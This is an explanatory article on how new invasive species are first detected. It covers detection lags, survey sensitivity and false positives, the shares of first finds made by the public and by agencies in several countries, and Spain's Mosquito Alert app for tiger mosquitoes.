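# How new invasive species are first found: environmental DNA, sentinel sites, port surveillance and public reports

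## First detection and how detection tools are judged

An invasive species is an animal, plant, fungus or microbe that people have carried, on purpose or by accident, outside its native region, where it spreads and does damage. Some escape from gardens or fish ponds. Others travel unnoticed as larvae in packing wood, infections in nursery plants or organisms in ships' ballast water. Governments try to keep invasive species out and, when that fails, to find and remove them while they are still few. A *first detection* is the first confirmed record of a species in a country or region where it did not live before. It can come from a trapping programme, a laboratory that tests river water, or a gardener who photographs an odd wasp.

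### From arrival to first detection

*Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* divides an invasion into four stages (transport, introduction, establishment and spread), separated by barriers such as survival, reproduction and dispersal. A species can fail at any stage. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* defines a population as established once it is large enough to sustain itself, and as invasive only if its range then grows dramatically. An *incursion* is the arrival of a species in a new area, before anyone knows whether it has established there for good.

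First detection can happen anywhere along this line. An inspector may find a live beetle in the crate that brought it, or a botanist may recognise a fungus that has been killing trees for a decade. The time between arrival and first detection is the *detection lag*. Researchers usually have to reconstruct it afterwards, because an unnoticed arrival leaves no date. *Historical ecology of a biological invasion* used remains in cores of sea-floor sediment to show that *Anadara transversa*, a bivalve, had been in the northern Adriatic since the 1970s, about 25 years before its first detection. Researchers have also used dated specimens in museums and private collections to find a lag of 25 years for a fish, *Fistularia commersonii*, and 150 years for a brackish-water bivalve in Great Britain. Such specimens survive by chance, so these cases cannot show what lag is typical.

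In the Adriatic case, the lag matched the long period before the bivalve established itself, and biologists detected it as soon as it did. A long lag therefore does not always mean careless searching, because a population can stay for years at a size that almost no search would find. For land pests, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has estimated how long detection in the EU would take. The medians in its *Report on the methodology applied by EFSA to provide a quantitative assessment* include about 10 years for the Asian longhorned beetle, just under 11 for the emerald ash borer (a beetle that kills ash trees) and 16.5 for the Siberian moth. These estimates are judgements with wide margins. For the ash borer, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile runs from under 3 years to nearly 19.

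### Why delay makes removal harder

During the lag the population breeds and spreads, and the area a removal team must search grows faster than the lag does. For example, a species that spreads outward from a port by one kilometre a year in every direction occupies about 1,300 hectares after two years and about 31,000 after ten, so a lag five times as long leads to an area 25 times as large.

Past eradication campaigns succeeded more often when the infested area was small. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns against Alien Species?* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) covers 173 attempts worldwide to eradicate invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, of which 50.9% succeeded. The success rate was 66.7% where the infested area was below 4,905 hectares, roughly a circle of 4 km radius, and 32.5% where it was larger. Among the larger infestations, 46.6% of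 campaigns succeeded if they began within 11 months of someone first noticing the problem, against 15.2% of those that began later. In a smaller compilation of 53 infestations by Rejmánek and Pitcairn, cited in *Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy*, the success rate was about 50% for areas between 0.1 and 1 hectare and about 25% for areas between 100 and 1,000 hectares.

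Pluess and colleagues also found that campaigns were likely to succeed if the reaction time was under roughly four years, but not if it was longer. They counted reaction time from either the organism's arrival or its detection, depending on the records, so the four-year figure mixes the detection lag with the time an agency took to act afterwards. They also scored campaigns still running at the end of 2009 as failures. There is probably a bias in the other direction too, because agencies seldom start a campaign against a species that has clearly spread beyond control, so the species with the longest lags may be missing from the data.

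There is less evidence on the cost of eradication. Costs rise with area, and beyond some size a campaign is no longer economically viable, as the account of the Italian beetle eradication notes. But Pluess and colleagues found even rough cost estimates for fewer than half of the campaigns they studied, and left costs out of their analysis. Estimates of the cost of failing to remove a pest are easier to find. *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that kills olive trees, was first found in Europe in 2013, and probably arrived in ornamental coffee plants from Costa Rica. *Unlocking plant health survey data* (Combes, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites a projected cost to the Italian olive industry of up to about €5 billion over 50 years.

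### Inspection at the border, surveillance behind it

A first detection can come from border inspection or post-border surveillance. Border inspectors examine goods one shipment at a time to decide whether each is clean enough to enter. Post-border surveillance checks land, water, plants and animals inside the country for species already living there. Inspectors cannot open everything, so surveillance has to find the species they miss.

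A common rule in the fruit trade has inspectors examine 600 pieces from a consignment. *Inferring fruit infestation prevalence from a combination of pre-harvest monitoring and consignment sampling data* (Caley, Gladish and colleagues, 2024) explains that this sample gives a perfect inspector 95% confidence of detecting an infestation of 0.5%, or one fruit in 200. If only 100 fruit in a consignment of 100,000 carry larvae, a perfect inspector who examines 600 pieces will miss all of them about 55% of the time. Real inspectors also overlook some of the infested fruit they examine. One who recognises only a tenth of it would detect the 0.5% infestation about 26% of the time.

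Behind the border, agencies and researchers use several kinds of tool:

- Trained people inspect trees, crops, livestock or harbour walls by eye. This is still the mainstay: in the UK, *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance* notes, visual detection gave the first finds of foot and mouth disease, bluetongue, ash dieback and ramorum disease.
- Traps draw insects with a scent, a light or a colour, and staff empty them on a schedule. A trap is of little use for a species that does not respond to its lure.
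- A *sentinel* is a plant, animal or device that an agency places where an invader is likely to arrive and inspects regularly. A beehive beside a port is one example.
- *Environmental DNA* (eDNA) is genetic material that organisms shed into water, soil or air. A field team collects a sample, and a laboratory searches it for the target species with the *polymerase chain reaction* (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to see or measure. Nobody has to catch the animal.
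- Members of the public, farmers, foresters and amateur naturalists report what they come across, by phone, website or app.

These tools serve two kinds of surveillance. In *targeted surveillance*, an agency plans a search for named species at chosen sites. *General surveillance* covers finds by people who were not part of a planned search. Many papers call the two kinds "active" and "passive". The *Surveillance guide* (2021), a manual from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) for national plant health services, calls the planned kind "specific surveillance" and includes museums, universities and scientific journals among the sources of the general kind. *The role of passive surveillance and citizen science in plant health* (Brown, Pérez-Sierra and colleagues, 2020) places the two at the ends of a spectrum, with trained volunteers in between.

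Targeted surveys and general surveillance each cover a weakness of the other. A targeted survey follows a design and records which trees were checked and found healthy, so analysts can calculate how strongly a negative result suggests that a pest is absent. But surveyors are looking for species on a list. General surveillance can turn up species that nobody had thought to list, and members of the public make many first finds this way. An amateur enthusiast for plant galls, for example, first detected the oriental chestnut gall wasp in England by sending samples to the official laboratory. A lack of public reports is harder to interpret, though, because people report from places they visit, notice showy symptoms sooner than subtle ones, and rarely report having seen nothing. Brown and colleagues therefore stress that analysts must work out how likely an observer is both to notice a given pest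 and to report it.

### Sensitivity and repeated looks

Any of these tools can miss a species that is present or give a *false positive*, which is a positive result when the living species is absent. A method's *sensitivity* is the probability that it gives a positive result when the target is present. Its *specificity* is the probability that it gives a negative result when the target is absent, so the false positive rate is one minus the specificity.

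Combes and colleagues measured how often people who inspect trees by eye miss signs of disease and how often they report signs that are not there. They sent 23 trained volunteers along marked routes in two English parks to examine up to 175 labelled oaks for three signs of acute oak decline, a disease that involves bacteria and a native beetle. An expert who had monitored the same trees for over a decade provided the reference answers. Sensitivity was the number of trees where both the volunteer and the expert recorded a sign, divided by the number where the expert did. It varied widely between volunteers and between signs. Weeping patches on the trunk were the most reliable sign. Volunteers often missed the beetle's exit holes, which are 3 to 5 mm across, but seldom reported one that was not there. Many volunteers did about as well as chance at identifying cracks in the bark.

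The most relevant result for early detection is that sensitivity rose with the number of signs on a tree. A newly infested tree has few signs, and none before symptoms appear. A new species is therefore hard to find both because it occupies few trees and because an inspector who examines an infested tree is more likely to overlook it. Sensitivity measured in an advanced outbreak will overestimate how well the method works in a new one.

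Low sensitivity has an obvious remedy, which is to look again. If one look finds a target that is present with probability *p*, it misses with probability 1 − *p*. If the looks are independent, *n* of them all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so

probability of at least one find = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose that one water sample has a 0.2 probability of detecting a fish's DNA when the fish is in the river. Ten samples then have a probability of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89, of detecting it at least once, and fourteen samples raise the probability above 0.95. A less sensitive tool that an agency can afford to use many times can therefore be more likely to find a species than a more sensitive tool it can afford to use only once.

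The formula assumes that the looks are independent, and in the field they often are not. In one example, the current carries DNA past the sampling point on only half of all days, and each sample taken on those days succeeds with probability 0.4. The average probability of success per sample is still 0.2, but ten samples from a single day find the fish with a probability of only about 0.5, because on the other days every sample fails. Spreading the samples over several days recovers most of the lost probability. Similarly, ten inspections of a tree without symptoms are little better than one.

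### What a positive result is worth

Repeated surveys also make a false positive more likely. If each survey has a 2% chance of a false positive, ten surveys of a site where the species is absent will produce at least one about 18% of the time. This matters more when the target species is rare, and new invaders are very rare.

The measure here is the *positive predictive value*, the share of positive results that are true. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a species has invaded 1% of sites and that a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. An agency tests 10,000 sites once each. Of the 100 invaded sites, 80 test positive. Of the 9,900 clean sites, 2% also test positive, which is 198. The agency holds 278 positives, and 80 of them, about 29%, are true. In general, with *q* for the share of sites invaded, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate,

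positive predictive value = *sq* / (*sq* + *f*(1 − *q*)).

The share of positives that are true also depends on how common the species is. If the species had invaded 10% of sites, about 82% of positives would be true with the same test. A method that performed well in a heavily infested region can therefore produce mostly false alarms at the edge of the range, where people use it to look for a first detection.

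The usual remedy is to test positive sites again. If the agency retests the 278 positive sites and the errors are independent, 64 of the invaded sites and about 4 of the clean ones test positive again, and the share of positive results that are correct rises to 94%. However, the agency also dismisses 16 invaded sites that the first test had found. Retesting works poorly when the same error recurs. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Environmental DNA as a Tool for Invasive Species Detection and Management* (2022) notes that an organism's DNA in a sample may mean that the organism is present, was there recently, or lives in a connected habitat. In the last two cases, a second sample may well test positive too, even though the laboratory has made no mistake and there is no living invader at the site.

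### What a negative result is worth

A search that finds nothing can be strong evidence that a species is absent or almost no evidence, depending on how sensitive the search was. Suppose a port has 20 traps, each with a 1% chance per season of catching a beetle population that is present. Together, the traps have about an 18% chance of detecting that population. If an official put the chance of an invasion at 10% before the season, a season of empty traps should lower that estimate to only about 8%. If the traps together had a 95% chance of detecting the population, the estimate would fall to about 0.6%.

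To be usable, a negative survey result needs to include the *design prevalence*, which is the level of infestation the survey was designed to detect, and the confidence that the survey would have detected it. According to *Assessing delimiting strategies to identify the infested zones of quarantine plant pests*, if a survey with a confidence level of 0.8 and a design prevalence of 0.1 finds no pest, planners can be 80% confident that fewer than 10% of the trees have it. The required sample size depends on the sensitivity of the method, and planners who overestimate that sensitivity will stop sampling too early.

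European regulators have rejected a survey because it was not sensitive enough. EU rules ask territories that claim to be free of the tapeworm *Echinococcus multilocularis* to show a 95% probability of detecting it at a prevalence of 1%. Northern Ireland examined 270 samples and assumed a test sensitivity of 0.99. EFSA's *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2020* found that the survey's probability of detection was only 0.934 even on that assumption, and 0.881 with the test sensitivity of 0.78 that EFSA had suggested. It also found that the 0.99 lacked adequate scientific evidence. Great Britain assumed a test sensitivity of 0.78, examined 433 samples and passed with 0.966.

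Combes and colleagues observe that plant health laboratories routinely validate their diagnostic tests. Visual inspection decides which samples reach the laboratory, but they note that hardly anyone measures how reliably it detects pests. Without that figure, nobody can work out the probability that a pest is absent when a survey finds none, or how far a pest had spread by the time it was first detected.

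Managers face the same gap at the end of a campaign, when they must decide whether the last individual is gone. Many rely on a rule of thumb, such as two years without a find for animal pests. *Invasive species eradication* argues that such rules ignore the cost of being wrong. Stopping too soon lets survivors spread and searching too long wastes money, so the sensible stopping point depends on how sensitive the searches are and how much each mistake would cost. Surviving Argentine ant nests may occupy only a few metres of ground, and *Using spatially explicit surveillance models to provide confidence in the eradication of an invasive ant* argues that a waiting period without finds does not prove that the ants are gone.

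## Who made the first find: counts from the United States, New Zealand, Australia and Europe

Measuring the sensitivity of a whole country's surveillance is hard, because nobody knows how many new species there were to find. It is easier to list the species that were found and who found each one. Researchers and officials have made such counts for the United States, New Zealand, Australia and Washington State, and a European team has compared the dates of official records with those on public recording websites. In the national and state counts, people outside government and research made roughly a third of the finds or more. But the counts differ in what they include as a find and whom they include in the public, and none of them measures how many species a country misses.

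### The United States, 2010 to 2018

Epanchin-Niell, Thompson and Treakle (2021), in *Public Contributions to Early Detection of New Invasive Pests*, compiled first detections of plant pests in the United States from 2010 through 2018. The dataset holds 169 pests, according to Resources for the Future's *A Secret Weapon in the Fight against Invasive Species*, an article from the research institution where the three worked. They sorted the finders into three groups:

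- Government agencies made between 32% and 56% of the finds, through surveys of particular crops, pests and high-risk sites.
- Researchers and extension staff, the specialists who advise farmers and gardeners locally, made between 8% and 17%.
- "Independent sources", meaning members of the public and the operators of farms and nurseries, made between 27% and 60%.

The ranges are wide because nobody had collected data for this purpose. When a new plant pest turns up, or officials seriously suspect that one has, the federal Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service convenes an advisory group to assess the threat. In an interview for Resources Radio's *It Takes a Village*, Epanchin-Niell explained that many of these assessments include a sentence or two on how the pest was first found, but often too little to identify the finder. An assessment may record only that the report came from Washington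 State, so it is unclear whether the state's agriculture department found the pest itself or was following up a call about someone's back garden. Similarly, an extension agent might have found a pest on a routine field visit or while visiting a homeowner worried about a tree.

The three lower limits add up to 67%, so the first finder is uncertain for about a third of the pests, or some 56 species. If independent sources found all of these first, their share would rise from 27% to 60%, which is exactly the upper limit. It seems, then, that a householder or grower was a possible first finder in practically every doubtful case. Depending on how the doubtful cases are assigned, independent sources found anywhere from fewer than half as many pests as agencies to nearly twice as many, so the data don't show which group found more.

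The study calls these finds "independent" instead of the usual "passive" because a farmer who checks a crop for disease is searching actively, though not for an agency. The category is therefore broader than news coverage suggests. Resources for the Future's press release *The American Public Is Responsible for Identifying Over a Quarter of New Invasive Species* (2021) credits "members of the general public" with at least 27% of finds, but includes farm and nursery operators in that group. Epanchin-Niell told Resources Radio that ordinary members of the community made the largest proportion of the independent finds. An agency that wants more reports still needs to know how many finds each group made, since a leaflet for gardeners and a training day for nursery staff reach different people.

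Independent sources found much the same mix of pests as the agencies did, including both insects and diseases. They also found at least 31% of the pests likely to do serious economic or environmental damage, slightly above their minimum share of all pests. The gap is too small to suggest that the public is especially good at finding dangerous species, but the 31% share does suggest that people notice more than harmless ones. The dataset cannot show how many harmless species the public reports, because it includes only species that federal officials thought worth assessing.

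Who made the first find clearly depended on the setting. Epanchin-Niell told The Wildlife Society for *American public helps detect invasive pests* that the public was the main source of finds on private land. She suggested to Resources Radio that people notice changes in a garden they see every day but may think nothing of a diseased tree they pass on a forest walk. Agency staff also have less access to private gardens, so residential finds may reflect who had access as much as who was observant.

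The study judged how early a find was by the pest's known distribution at the time. Independent sources and agency surveys contributed comparably to finds of pests that still had a narrow distribution. Epanchin-Niell cautioned that agency records may better reflect a pest's true range, because agencies have the tools to map it, while a public report may come with little detail. A pest can look narrowly distributed because nobody has yet searched the next county, which would make public finds look earlier than they were.

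### What the other counts include

The American study compares its result with three earlier ones: a New Zealand figure from a 2018 article by Carolyn Bleach, a Washington State study by Looney and colleagues (2016), and Carnegie and Nahrung's *Post-Border Forest Biosecurity in Australia* (2019). Presented together, the results look like measurements of the same quantity.

| Place and period | What the count covers | Share from the public and industry |
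|---|---|---|
| United States, 2010–2018 | 169 new plant pests | 27–60% |
| New Zealand, one year | Reports that officials investigated | 63% public, 10% industry |
| Australia, 20 years | 34 new forest pests | 36% |
| Washington State, 24 years | New pest detections in the state | 36% |

The New Zealand figure matches the numbers in an annual report by Bleach, an adviser at the Ministry for Primary Industries, in the ministry's quarterly journal *Surveillance* (2018). In the year to June 2018, the plant health team handled 1,260 notifications from the public, industry, scientists and other officials. Investigators closed 677 immediately because they saw no biological risk, and looked further into the other 583. The general public had sent 367 of those 583 (63%), and industry had sent 60 (10%).

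These percentages are of reports, and 322 of the 583 investigations were negative. Another 164 confirmed a biological risk, often a single batch of insects in imported goods. One household found an African powderpost beetle, a species absent from New Zealand, in a baseball bat from a department store. Three reports concerned stink bugs in vehicles or vehicle parts from Japan. A few insects can start a population, but finding them this way is more like a late border inspection than the discovery of a species already living in the country. Staff referred five of the positive cases to other parts of the ministry, and three of these became full biosecurity responses. One was great willowherb, a weed growing in several areas of Canterbury that nobody had previously recorded in New Zealand.

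The 63% also leaves out targeted surveillance, because the ministry reports separately on its fruit fly and gypsy moth trapping and its surveys of high-risk sites. Investigators followed up 39% of the public's notifications and 97% of those from scientists, so the public's share fell from 74% of all notifications to 63% of those pursued. A count that covered only species new to the country and included the ministry's own surveys might well have given the public a smaller share.

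The American authors concluded that independent sources find a smaller proportion of new pests in the United States than in New Zealand. Epanchin-Niell gave plausible reasons: New Zealand law requires people to report new pests, and children there learn about invasive species at school. The difference may be real, but comparing a percentage of investigated phone calls with a percentage of newly arrived species is poor evidence for it.

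The Australian count is closer to the American one because both cover new species. But Carnegie and Nahrung grouped the detections by type of surveillance, including forest health surveillance, high-risk site surveillance and trapping for particular pests, rather than by who made the find. A forestry worker who notices a sick tree on a day off is outside any survey, yet has far more training than most of the public. The numbers are also small. A share of 36% is about a dozen pests, so reclassifying one would move it by three points. If the 34 pests are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 52%.

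In Washington State, it is difficult to decide how to classify finds that involve extension staff. Washington State University's *Paper showcases extension entomology role in detecting new pests* describes an article in *American Entomologist*, apparently the same study, and credits the university's extension programmes with close to a quarter of new insect pest detections over 20 years. The national study attributed at most 17% to research and extension staff. Washington's extension work includes the Master Gardener programme, which encourages people to submit unfamiliar insects for identification. If a gardener brings in a beetle and an entomologist recognises it, one analyst could reasonably record an independent find and another an extension find.

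A state count can also include pests that residents of other states have already reported. People who have read about an insect spreading nearby are more likely to recognise it, so the public may make a larger share of the first finds in a state count than in a count of species new to the whole country.

### European records and public platforms

González-Moreno, Anđelković and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen science platforms can effectively support early detection of invasive alien species*, compared dates, which avoided the problem of identifying the finder. They checked whether a new species had appeared on a citizen science platform before or after its official first record, meaning the one in the scientific literature or a government source. These platforms are websites and apps, such as iNaturalist and Observation.org, where volunteers post sightings of plants and animals, often with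 a photograph. Most were not designed to find invasive species.

The team started with a database of first records from 2010 to 2021 for European countries other than Russia. A group of 28 researchers from 13 countries checked it and added missing records, which brought it to 1,981 official first records, each for one species in one country. The team then searched about 220 million sightings from 22 platform datasets, going back to 1990, for the earliest sighting of the same species in the same country. They found one for 687 of the 1,981. For each pair they subtracted the official year from the platform year, so a negative result means the platform was earlier.

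The platform was earlier in 18% of the pairs, the two dates fell in the same year in 31%, and the official record was earlier in 50%. On average, the official record was 1.13 years earlier. The study's headline result is that platforms were at least as early as official sources in half of the cases.

That half is a share of the paired records only. The other 1,294 official records, about 65% of the total, had no matching platform sighting. Out of all 1,981 records, platforms were as early or earlier for about 17% and strictly earlier for about 6%. Plants, insects and birds make up a larger share of the paired records than of the full list. Many of the unpaired species, such as microscopic organisms, are probably hard for a volunteer with a phone to photograph or name. But the search began from official records, so it would have missed any species that volunteers had posted and no official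 had recorded.

In the same-year cases, a volunteer's sighting may have become the official record, an official announcement may have sent volunteers out to look, or two people may have found a conspicuous species independently. The team could not tell which had happened, because official records often do not mention where the information came from. *Incursion Preparedness, Citizen Science and Early Detection of Invasive Insects* describes a find in southern France that could be credited to a member of the public, a platform, a museum or a scientist. In April 2023 a woman photographed an unfamiliar insect in her garden, identified it as a whitefly of the genus *Aleurocanthus*, and posted the pictures on a site run by the national natural history museum. The expert who checked sightings of that insect group, and who later co-wrote the paper, confirmed the genus from the pictures.

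González-Moreno and colleagues then used a regression model to see which species appeared on platforms sooner, allowing for differences between countries. Vertebrates appeared sooner than plants or invertebrates. Two thirds of the vertebrates were birds, which many people watch and can name, though some early bird sightings may have been of stray individuals that did not qualify for an official first record. Species with many sightings on the platforms also appeared sooner. Species that volunteers had already seen in a neighbouring country appeared about three years sooner, and the researchers suggest that naturalists hear about them from one another. The total amount of recording in a country made no detectable difference.

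For species on the EU's list of invasive species "of Union concern", which member states must monitor, platform records came nearly five years later relative to official records than they did for other species. The team took this as a sign that targeted surveillance works. But only 21 of the 687 pairs involved a species that was on the list or under consideration for it, and the effect was no longer significant when the team left out the Belgian data. Governments must also notify one another about listed species, so some of the difference may come from faster paperwork after a find, whoever made it. Official records had no such advantage for species under EU quarantine rules, but with only 13 pairs the analysis could easily have missed a real one.

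Belgium, which has a very active recording community, supplied 338 of the 687 pairs, while the median country supplied eight, so the percentages for Europe largely reflect Belgium. The platform sightings end in August 2021. If officials recorded a species in 2019, a later sighting by a volunteer counted only if it came within about two years, whereas an earlier one could date from any year back to 1990. The pairs therefore miss slow platform records for recent arrivals, which makes the platforms look quicker than they were. The effects of species traits held up in a version of the model that allowed for the cut-off, but that does not correct the split between earlier and later records. Some errors have the opposite effect, because many local projects and social media groups do not share their sightings with the database the team searched.

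### Does a public find mean an early find?

*Why we do it*, a New Zealand Ministry for Primary Industries web page on biosecurity, describes community-wide general surveillance as "proven to give the best early warning" of exotic pests. *Catching invasives with curiosity* (Roe, Greenwood and Coyle, 2024) supports the milder claim that the public can make important first finds, with cases in which curious members of the public found a prominent pest, such as the spotted lanternfly. These cases do not show that public finds tend to be early, because an author who collects famous public finds has no reason to include pests that people overlooked for years.

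Public first detections differ by species, as two American cases show. In December 2019, a man in Washington State found a huge dead insect on his porch and recognised it from a video as an Asian giant hornet. A single specimen was enough. In Brooklyn in 1996, a resident was the first to report the Asian longhorned beetle, after noticing damage to street trees. The beetle's larvae feed inside the wood, so they had been feeding for some time before anyone could see the damage. A table of first finders would count both cases as public detections without showing this difference.

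A reporting system can also receive many calls and still be slow. New Zealand set up its hotline in 1998. By 2009 officials had started a project to improve the reports, according to *NZ general surveillance program plant health*, a set of slides from the Australian Department of Agriculture. Some sectors and regions were reporting late, people were not reporting diseases that resembled familiar ones, and many calls were of little value, especially those about plants.

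Comparing two record dates does not solve the problem either. If an official and a volunteer both record a beetle in 2015, the difference between the dates is zero, even if the beetle arrived in 1995. The same problem arises when a species is found where nobody had looked before, as *Integrating Citizen Science and Field Sampling into Next-Generation Early-Warning Systems* points out. The paper is by researchers in Spain, where residents' reports are the only way of detecting invasive mosquitoes in some regions.

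A proper test would compare the detection lags of public and agency finds for similar species, because agencies look for the pests they expect and the public finds the rest. The American comparison of distributions comes closest to this, and it suggests that public finds are no later on average than agency finds. The evidence is weak, because it is uncertain who made about a third of the finds and the ranges of many pests are poorly known, but it is better than a collection of success stories.

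### A share of finds is not a sensitivity

The public's share of first finds counts only the pests that somebody found, and it also depends on how hard the agencies searched. So if the public made half of the first finds in a country, a new pest there would not necessarily have a 50% chance of being found by the public.

For an illustration, suppose 100 new pests arrive in each of two countries. In both, the public finds any given pest within five years with probability *p* = 0.3. Agencies find it with probability *a* = 0.1 in the first country, where they search little, and *a* = 0.5 in the second. If the two kinds of search are independent, and each gets the credit for half of the pests that both find, then

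public share of first finds = *p*(1 − *a*/2) / (*p* + *a* − *pa*).

In the first country the two together find 37 of the 100 pests, and the public's share of those finds is 77%. In the second they find 65, and the public's share is 35%. The public is equally good at finding pests in both countries, but the first, where the public's share is higher, misses 63 pests and the second misses 35. If the probabilities in the first country were ten times lower, at 0.03 and 0.01, the public's share would still be about 75%, although 96 of the 100 pests would go undetected.

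Agencies' search effort varies between species and over time. In the United States, much of the planned searching goes through the Cooperative Agricultural Pest Survey (CAPS), a joint federal and state programme. Minutes of the National CAPS Committee (*National Cooperative Agricultural Pest Survey Committee (NCC)*, 2025) show that the programme's 2024 surveys targeted 92 of 103 priority pests, and that on average 83% of the participants' surveys were for pests on that list. An agency is much less likely to be the first to find a species outside the list. The agencies' share of finds therefore depends on their budget and how well they predicted what would arrive, as well as on the quality of their traps and inspectors. In Australia, Carnegie and Nahrung report more finds from specific surveillance since 2010. This increase lowers the public's share of finds even if people are as observant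 as before.

The European study found that the platforms had recorded 35% of the species officials knew to be present, which is the study's closest figure to a sensitivity. Some volunteers went looking only after an official announcement, which inflates the figure, and some species had arrived too recently for volunteers to have come across them, which lowers it. The figure also covers only invaders that officials eventually found, which may be easier to spot than the ones nobody found.

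Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by searching twice and counting how many individuals turn up in both searches. In the second country of the example, the public finds 30 pests, agencies find 50, and 15 are on both lists. Multiplying 30 by 50 and dividing by 15 gives 100, the true number. A list of first finders can't be used this way because it leaves out everyone who found the pest second. If agencies also recorded later finds, and whether the finder already knew about the first, analysts could attempt the same calculation for real pests. The result would probably be too low, since the public and the agencies both tend to find conspicuous species, so their lists overlap more than those of two independent searches would.

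A government setting a survey budget needs to know how likely the public is to detect a pest. Epanchin-Niell and colleagues point to earlier modelling in which agency surveys were worth more where a pest was unlikely to be found by other means. They also cite an estimate from Queensland, Australia, that $1 million spent on public engagement in a fire ant programme achieved a level of detection that would have cost $60 million through agency surveillance. Residents had been asked to look for a known ant, so the estimate is weak evidence of how likely people are to notice a species nobody has warned them about.

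## Reports from the public at work: tiger mosquitoes in Spain and invasive hornets

The Asian tiger mosquito (*Aedes albopictus*) can carry dengue, chikungunya and Zika. Scientists first detected it in Spain in 2004, and it has since spread along the Mediterranean coast and inland, often in vehicles and cargo. It has white stripes on a black body and bites in daytime, so residents tend to notice it. Since June 2014 they have been able to report it through Mosquito Alert, a phone app that Spanish public research institutions set up. Health authorities and researchers also look for the species with egg traps, small dark containers of water where females lay eggs. Both methods have been in use for a decade, so researchers can compare public reports directly with planned searches.

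### From a photograph to an official record

A participant photographs an adult mosquito, and the app sends the picture with its location. Image-recognition software first classifies the picture. Three entomologists from a pool of 137 volunteers then judge it separately, looking for three features of the insect's body. The system combines their answers and a supervisor checks the result. If the picture shows a "probable" or "confirmed" tiger mosquito in a new place, the project tells the Ministry of Health, which alerts the regional health authority. The region is supposed to confirm the species in the field, usually with egg traps, before the sighting enters the official record.

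In May 2020 a resident of Elgoibar, in the Basque Country, sent a picture of a different invader, the Japanese bush mosquito (*Aedes japonicus*), and in June a second resident sent one from nearby. The project contacted both through their phones, and they agreed to give up their anonymity and collected larvae. A field team arrived on 6 July, 51 days after the first picture, and found larvae in a drum and a flower pot (Eritja, Delacour-Estrella and colleagues, 2021, *At the tip of an iceberg*).

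The process can now be much faster. Since 2023 the software has alerted regional officials directly when it identifies the species with high confidence and the municipality has no earlier record. Entomologists still check the less certain pictures. When a resident of Galicia photographed the region's first known tiger mosquito in August 2023, the regional surveillance team confirmed it in the field in less than 72 hours.

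### Citizens and egg traps compared

*Citizen science provides a reliable and scalable tool to track disease-carrying mosquitoes* (Palmer, Oltra and colleagues, 2017) compared the app with nearly every egg trap in Spain, more than 1,500 in all, during 2014 and 2015. Together, the two methods found tiger mosquitoes in 274 municipalities with no earlier record. The app alone found them in 108, the traps alone in 99, and both methods in the other 67.

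| New municipalities, 2014–2015 | Found by citizens alone | Found by traps alone |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 108 | 99 |
| Share bordering the known range | 19% | 60% |
| Median distance from the known range | 17 km | 0 km |
| Mean distance from the known range | 37 km | 20 km |

Officials usually put traps inside the known range or just beyond its edge, so the median of zero is largely a result of where the traps were. The mosquito travels in cars and lorries as well as by flying, so some of its new colonies were far from any trap, in places where app users live.

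The app missed many places too. Of 112 municipalities where traps collected eggs in 2015, it had a positive report in 53, a sensitivity of 47%. Of 125 municipalities where traps collected nothing, it had a positive report in four, a false positive rate of about 3%. Palmer and colleagues conclude that nearly all the app's finds are true, but the 3% does not establish that. Spain had up to 7,495 municipalities without the mosquito, so a 3% rate would produce about 225 false positives. The app reported the mosquito in only 175 new municipalities, and traps had confirmed 67 of those. The true rate across the country must therefore be well below 3%, probably because nobody sent pictures from many municipalities and because traps missed mosquitoes in some of the four doubtful cases. Field visits are better evidence, although there were few of them. In Andalusia, officials set traps in five municipalities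 where people had sent reliable pictures and found the mosquito in four.

The two-list calculation from the previous section gives a total of about 434 municipalities (175 found through the app times 166 found by traps, divided by the 67 found by both), 160 more than the two methods found together. The estimate is rough. Citizen reports prompted the trapping in at least 11 municipalities, which lowers it, while traps and app users tended to cover different places, which raises it.

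Palmer and colleagues put the cost of the app at €1.23 per square kilometre per month and that of the traps at €9.36, nearly eight times as much. Their calculation treats a cell of about 20 square kilometres as covered for a fortnight if one participant's phone was there, even though carrying a phone involves much less searching than running a trap. By a rough estimate, the two methods cost about the same per new municipality where the mosquito was found. The app cost €300,000 and found it in 175. The traps found it in 166, and the country's 1,558 traps would have cost roughly €313,000 if they all cost as much as those in a Murcia programme, which spent about €181,000 on 900 traps. The app's costs should rise more slowly as it covers more ground, since 97% of Murcia's spending went on labour and transport.

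The 2025 review *Integrating Citizen Science and Field Sampling into Next-Generation Early-Warning Systems* extends the comparison to 2024. From 2014 onwards, field sampling found the mosquito first in 930 municipalities and the app in 335, while both recorded it in the same year in another 98. The app made about a quarter of the sole first finds, down from 39% in 2014–2015. Its finds were still farther from the nearest municipality with an earlier record, at a mean of 21.6 km against 11.3 km for field sampling. The app also gave the first report of the species in seven of Spain's 19 regions.

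However, officials had not verified 184 of the 335 citizen finds in the field, and 77 of those rested on a single report. Users can set the location by hand, so someone who photographs a mosquito on holiday could mistakenly record it in their home town. Some of the longest jumps beyond the known range may be errors of this kind. Three early reports from the Madrid area, between 2014 and 2016, were never confirmed in the field, and the review treats them as unreliable.

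### Why a first report need not mean a recent arrival

A first report shows only that a species had arrived by that date. Residents told investigators that the tiger mosquito had probably been in Spain for two years before it was detected in 2004. The Japanese bush mosquito, which a Mosquito Alert user first reported in Asturias in 2018, had probably been there since 2015. Even in Galicia, where the 2023 find was quickly confirmed, the mosquito seems to have arrived a year earlier.

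The area a species already occupies can also suggest that it arrived before anyone reported it. After the Japanese bush mosquito was reported in Asturias, the app asked users across northern Spain for more pictures, while field teams searched and entomologists looked out for the species on their days off. One found larvae in a stone trough during a family holiday in Cantabria. Ten days later another, unaware of that find, caught an adult less than 22 km away. The mosquito's estimated range grew from under 900 square kilometres in 2018 to over 7,000 in 2020. Some of that growth was probably real spread, but much of it must have come from people noticing mosquitoes that were already there.

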